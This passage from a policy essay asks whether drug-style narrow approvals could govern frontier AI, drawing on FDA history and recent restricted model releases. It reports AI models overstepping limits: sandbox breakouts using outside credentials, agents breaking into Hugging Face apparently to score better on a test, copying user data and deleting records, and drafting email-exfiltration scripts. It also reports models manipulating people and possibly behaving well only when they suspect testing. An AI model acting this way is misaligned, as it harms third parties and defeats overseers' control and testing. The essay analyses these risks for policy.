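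Most people probably hold a view between these two, caring a great deal about people now alive and somewhat about those to come. Another reader rebuilt Bostrom's model to find out how much that would matter. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, launching after eight months is best for existing people and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the extinction risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

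## Whether narrow approvals can satisfy both sides

A regulator can approve a product for some uses and not others. For example, it could let hospitals use an AI system to read scans while refusing to let the same system act on its own across the internet. One possible compromise is to require strict proof of safety from companies only for systems or uses that could end in catastrophe, and to approve everything else quickly. Patients would then get most of the cures without anyone having to risk extinction.

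An approval's scope is the users, tasks, settings and period it covers. Drug regulators have worked with narrow scopes for decades, so their experience is a good guide to how well the compromise might work.

### How narrow approvals leak in medicine

The FDA approves a drug for a specific condition, which appears on the label, and the company must run more trials to add another. But the FDA regulates companies, not the practice of medicine, so once a drug is on sale, doctors may prescribe it for any condition. Prescribing it for a condition not on the label is called off-label prescribing. In 2006, David Radley and two colleagues estimated that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support.

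Off-label prescribing helps some patients. Had more doctors been willing, heart-attack survivors could have received propranolol years before the FDA approved timolol for them. In 2000, Alex Tabarrok used off-label prescribing as evidence against the FDA, arguing that if doctors can judge a drug's second uses without the agency's proof of efficacy, they could judge its first uses too.

Off-label prescribing also harms some patients. In the 1990s, American doctors prescribed the diet drugs fenfluramine and phentermine together, although the FDA had approved them only separately. In 1997, doctors at the Mayo Clinic reported damaged heart valves in women who had taken both, and fenfluramine came off the market within months.

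Thalidomide shows that a regulator can enforce some of the limits in a narrow approval. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, but required that only registered doctors and pharmacies supply it and that women who could become pregnant take regular pregnancy tests. Doctors were soon prescribing it mostly for cancer, which the approval didn't mention. The FDA had worked to enforce the limit on who could take the drug, which mattered more than the limit on what it was used to treat.

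Medical devices are closer to the proposal for AI, because the FDA sorts them by risk. Carpenter (2024) notes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that only the most innovative and risky class has to go through full premarket approval. Most devices in the class below need only be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The DePuy ASR, an all-metal hip joint, reached American patients by this faster route. Its maker recalled it in 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one, because too many were failing early. AI companies release new versions of their models every few months, so a similar rule for AI could let a dangerous model through because it resembled earlier ones.

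### What an AI approval can limit

An AI approval could set the same kinds of limit as a medical one, and each has its own way of failing.

| What the approval limits | Medical counterpart | Possible limit on an AI system | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Only registered pharmacies supply thalidomide | Only vetted organisations get access | Someone shares or steals a login |
| Tasks | The label names a condition | Filters block requests about hacking or viruses | A user passes off a forbidden request as an allowed one |
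| Tools and autonomy | A nurse gives the injection, not the patient | The system suggests actions and a person carries them out | A customer connects it to software that acts without asking |
| Setting | Only hospitals use certain anaesthetics | The system runs only on the developer's servers, or only on machines with no internet connection | A thief copies the weights, or someone leaves a connection open |
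| Duration | A European conditional approval lasts one year at a time | Permission ends unless the company applies again | Customers come to depend on the system, and nobody dares to let it lapse |

### When a narrow approval beats both alternatives

The case for narrow approvals has four premises:

1. Most of the benefits are available inside the narrow scope.
2. Somebody can enforce the scope.
3. The system does no catastrophic harm before the approval decision.
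4. Widening the scope remains a separate decision that needs its own evidence.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the first two. Suppose that releasing a system without limits would save B lives and lose R lives on average, counting any catastrophe. A narrow approval keeps a share s of the benefits and a share f of the risk. It is better than refusing the system if sB is more than fR. It is better than full release if the risk it removes, (1 − f)R, is more than the benefits it gives up, (1 − s)B. So it is the best of the three choices when

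f/s < B/R < (1 − f)/(1 − s)

| Share of benefits kept (s) | Share of risk kept (f) | Values of B/R for which the narrow approval is best |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 to 9 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 to 1.06 |
| 50% | 50% | None |

A narrow approval can only be the best choice if its scope excludes a larger share of the danger than of the benefit. The better it does this, the more two people can disagree and still both prefer it. In the top row, the upper limit is 81 times the lower one. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.38 per cent and a specialist who puts it at 10 per cent differ by a factor of 26, so if they agreed about the benefits, both could prefer the narrow approval. In the third row, the limits differ by a factor of about two, and almost any two people who argue about AI differ by more than that.

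### Specialised tools and the larger gains

Some of the best evidence that narrow approvals could keep the benefits of AI comes from specialised systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. The company published predictions for about 200 million proteins in 2022, and two of the system's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists working with AI found at least as many breast cancers as pairs of radiologists working without it, and did 44 per cent less reading. Neither system could take over a computer network, so delaying them for fear of extinction would sacrifice their benefits without reducing that risk.

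The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, built a policy on this contrast in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Tools strong in only one or two of these would remain legal, under safety rules that get stricter the more they combine them. A protein predictor, for example, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, while a self-driving car is autonomous but can't do much besides drive.

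In October 2025 Aguirre's institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, signed it. The statement opens by saying that innovative AI tools could bring unprecedented health and prosperity, so its supporters can fairly deny wanting to stop medical progress.

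But a narrow system can still be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at a small drug-discovery company reported that software they used to avoid toxic molecules proposed thousands of them when they set it to seek toxicity instead. Such a tool can't escape human control, but it can help a poisoner, and regulators who assessed only autonomy would miss that risk.

Critics of these proposals reply that the largest gains need general systems. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He explicitly meant a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs them and invents new methods, rather than a better tool for analysing data. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools tend to turn into agents anyway, because a system that has to wait for a person at every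 step will lose to one that doesn't.

Amodei sells general systems, and his forecast is a guess, but AlphaFold doesn't refute it, because a protein's shape is one early step towards a medicine. The number of lives lost by withholding a general system depends on who is right. A year's delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, a figure that assumes the system would end all deaths. If specialised tools could deliver nine-tenths of that benefit, withholding the general system for a year would lose about 6 million lives, and reducing extinction risk by less than 0.1 percentage points would offset the loss. If they could deliver a tenth, the loss would be 56 million lives, and the reduction would have to be about 0.7 points. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and I suspect most people who are confident about it are relying on their views on AI in general.

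Narrow approvals are also difficult in biology, where the same requests often carry both the benefits and the dangers. Anthropic now sells its strongest model in two versions, Fable to the public and Mythos to organisations it has vetted. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), filters on the public version block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model. A scientist looking for a cancer drug can apply for the fuller version through a verification programme. If she doesn't know about the programme, or works somewhere that fails the vetting, the filter wrongly causes a small delay in her research.

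In Anthropic's own early testing, the November version blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests and 60 per cent fewer hacking requests than the version before it. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks protected nobody, which is the usual complaint about the FDA. Better filters can then reduce both kinds of error, as the longer driving test would.

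### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had comparable tools. This release, which prompted Hassett's remark about FDA drugs, is the best test so far of whether anyone can enforce a scope on a powerful model. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, the company's safety policy didn't require the restriction. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, and it restricted the model because broad access would help hackers.

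By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). An approval limited to defenders had brought much of the model's potential security benefit, although finding flaws was faster than fixing them.

The limit on users reportedly failed on the first day. A handful of people in a private online forum, one of whom worked for a contractor, got into the model on the day it was announced (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). They still had access two weeks later (Fortune, 2026) but reportedly didn't use it for hacking. All of this rests on one Bloomberg investigation, and Anthropic confirmed only that it was looking into the claim. A regulator could accept a restricted drug reaching a few curious strangers, because the harm would be limited, but the same leak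 of a system that could cause the catastrophe by itself would be as bad as a general release.

A limit on nationality worked no better. A regulator can only use a limit that the company is able to apply, and Anthropic evidently couldn't check its customers' nationality in one evening. The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, therefore ended in a shutdown for everybody.

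OpenAI limited access more by task than by user. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on its own scale. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers gets the full abilities.

Limiting an approval to certain users and tasks doesn't help much if the system itself doesn't keep to the limits. With drugs, only people such as doctors and patients can go beyond the approved use, but an AI model can also do so by itself. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 cases of models using social engineering, which means manipulating people to get a result. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and an OpenAI model for two, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

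Developers have made progress on this. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tasks. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 per cent. The rate fell thirteenfold within about five months, but the newer model still used files or passwords it shouldn't have in more than 50 tasks.

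The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Help Net Security reports that the new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Models that behaved well only because they suspected a test could have produced the same 3.1 per cent.

On this evidence, a company that runs a model on its own servers can keep most people within a narrow scope most of the time. That is enough for harms that grow with the number of people who get around the limits, but a single exception could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

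### How a narrow approval widens

In April Anthropic wrote that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, which the programmer Simon Willison described to his readers as the bad news. On 2 June it announced about 150 more partners. It also wrote that a public release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other company had yet developed. *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that by 10 June a model of the same class was open to the public with safeguards. The June directive followed two days later.

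The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, and the public got a filtered model rather than the one the partners had. But access went from 50 organisations to everyone in two months, and Anthropic, which stood to profit, made the decision. Under a drug-style approval system, it would have had to apply for each step and show what it had learned from the previous one.

Competition pushes in the same direction. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the strongest tools to defend themselves. A scope that covers that many organisations isn't narrow in any useful sense. Each month of holding back also leaves some defenders without help, so critics of delay can repeat the invisible-graveyard argument at every stage.

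Regulators also do not always insist on the evidence that is meant to support a wider approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. If a narrow approval for AI came with a promise of later research, a regulator would need a way to enforce that promise, such as an approval that expires.

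A bill in Congress would, on paper, make each step a separate decision. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before their first release and again after any "substantial modification". The agency would check whether a model could hack or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Each review would last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. But the developer could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

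That clause protects patients and customers from a slow agency. It would also release a model whose danger took more than 60 days to assess, and review matters most for those models.

### Where drug approval fits AI badly

The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and his co-author Carson Ezell asked what has to be true for approval to work. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing tied to a veto, so that a company may not take the next step until the regulator has seen the results. They say drug regulation assumes that the regulator can identify a product and its maker, knows roughly what can go wrong, and can measure how often it does. It also assumes that the regulator can see that a company is developing and testing a product.

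Frontier AI poses problems for nearly all of these. A molecule stays the same, but customers can train a model further or build it into other software, and either may change how dangerous it is. This makes it unclear what counts as a new product. The firm that deploys a model may not be the one that built it, and may know too little about it to test it properly. Aguirre's distinction between tools and agents has the same problem, because a customer can add the autonomy that the developer left out.

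Testing is a deeper problem. A drug reviewer knows to look for liver damage, and has decades of data on how often it occurs and where it leads. AI testers mostly try to provoke harmful behaviour, and can look only for harms they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Rising liver enzymes warn of a failing liver, but there is no agreed sign that an AI catastrophe is getting closer. Carpenter and Ezell consider this, along with the difficulty of enforcing the rules, the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI.

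They don't conclude that it can't be done. The 1906 law on medicines gave the US government no veto over new drugs, and the modern system took most of a century to develop. Training a frontier model needs so much computing power that inspectors might be able to detect it. Other countries may also follow a strict regulator instead of undercutting it, as Europe did when it moved from looser drug rules towards the American standard.

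Carpenter's earlier draft suggested that rules for AI might be easier to reverse than rules elsewhere, so governments could learn by trying out parts of an approval system. But the published paper warns that if the worst risks materialise while governments are still experimenting, the consequences may be hard to escape. A century of trial and error worked for medicines because the country survived each disaster and could pass new laws afterwards.

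Carpenter and Ezell also point out that building a model creates risk before anyone releases it. Someone might steal an unreleased model, whereas hardly anyone would steal a drug that failed its trials. They ask whether a company should need approval before a large training run, before certain later changes to a model, or even to operate a large data centre.

### The gate at release came too late in 2026

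This was mostly a theoretical worry when Carpenter and Ezell wrote. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a set of agents, AI systems that act on their own, using a model it hadn't released. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on the test. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.

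Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In each, somebody had mistakenly left a model connected to the internet during a test. One model reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, then copied user data and deleted records. Another compromised accounts unrelated to its task before it stopped. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

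Stuart Russell told a conference in India that month that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computers during the July episode. He called such events "significant loss of control". OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the exam. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a system can escape its limits while pursuing only a high score.

Nobody died, the companies regained control, and outsiders could study what had happened. The harms were recoverable, which is the standard that matters for extinction, and they gave the kind of warning that supporters of learning by doing hope for. The incidents are weak evidence that an AI system could escape permanently, but strong evidence that a model can do damage outside the company developing it before any decision about release, which the third premise assumes cannot happen.

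Mythos Preview is an example of the timing problem that didn't involve an accident. Anthropic opened an early version to widespread use by its own staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. It was the company's first such review, and it was done out of concern about the model's abilities. Partners got access in early April. The June order now invites developers to accept a government review in the 30 days before partners get access. For Mythos Preview, that review would have begun after staff had been using the model for more than a week. Anthropic wrote in a separate risk assessment that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data while the public had no access.

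Any approval that starts at release leaves out the system's most powerful uses and the people closest to it. A system with the wrong aims could also do the most damage during internal use, for example by tampering with the research meant to make its successors safe.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face, has the same gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The break-in involved an unreleased model in a structured test, so the bill would not have covered it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

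Compulsory testing could even make such accidents more common, because all the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability and an approval system would require more of those tests. Drug trials can kill people too, so an American company must submit its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days before it first gives an experimental drug to a person. The equivalent for AI would be to require a company to show that its isolation works before it gets permission to run a dangerous test. That permission would itself be a narrow approval, covering a few staff, a sealed setting and a fixed period. An inspector can check for a faulty connection without making any prediction about superintelligence.

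Finland and Norway called in September for compulsory testing before release and a legal ban on systems that fail. Even those measures would have come too late for the July agents, unless the rules also covered the tests themselves.

### Cases that a narrow scope settles

| Product | Does a narrow approval satisfy both sides? |
|---|---|
| Program that reads mammograms | Yes. Its benefits lie inside the scope, and it can't leave it. |
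| Model on the developer's servers that finds software flaws for vetted defenders | Largely. Leaks happen, but defenders can repair most of the damage. |
| The same model with its weights published | No. Nobody can enforce a scope on copies they don't control. |
| Model that helps design medicines and could help design a virus | In part. It depends on how well somebody can vet the users, and one bad user could do enormous harm. |
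| General system that acts on its own and might resist control | No. Its benefits come from the freedom that makes it dangerous, and the danger starts before release. |

Most AI products are like the mammogram reader. Someone who fears extinction has no reason to delay these, and someone who fears the invisible graveyard has no reason to object to strict rules elsewhere. If the dispute about an "FDA for AI" were mainly about such products, narrow approvals would end it. Chilson's worry about slowing the whole economy is also much weaker if officials keep the strict category small. Critics of the FDA would doubt that they can, and the history of the device rules suggests the opposite danger, that risky products end up in the faster process.

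The general system is different because both sides think it matters most. Amodei expects the cures to come from it, while Aguirre sees it as the source of the danger. The narrowest approval would let a few researchers study it on isolated machines, much as Bostrom's pause before full deployment would. That could satisfy someone who wants safety research, as long as the isolation held. In the meantime, it would not help patients who need what the system might discover unless the researchers could also use it to look for treatments, and then every result that left the laboratory would be a way for the system to affect the outside world.
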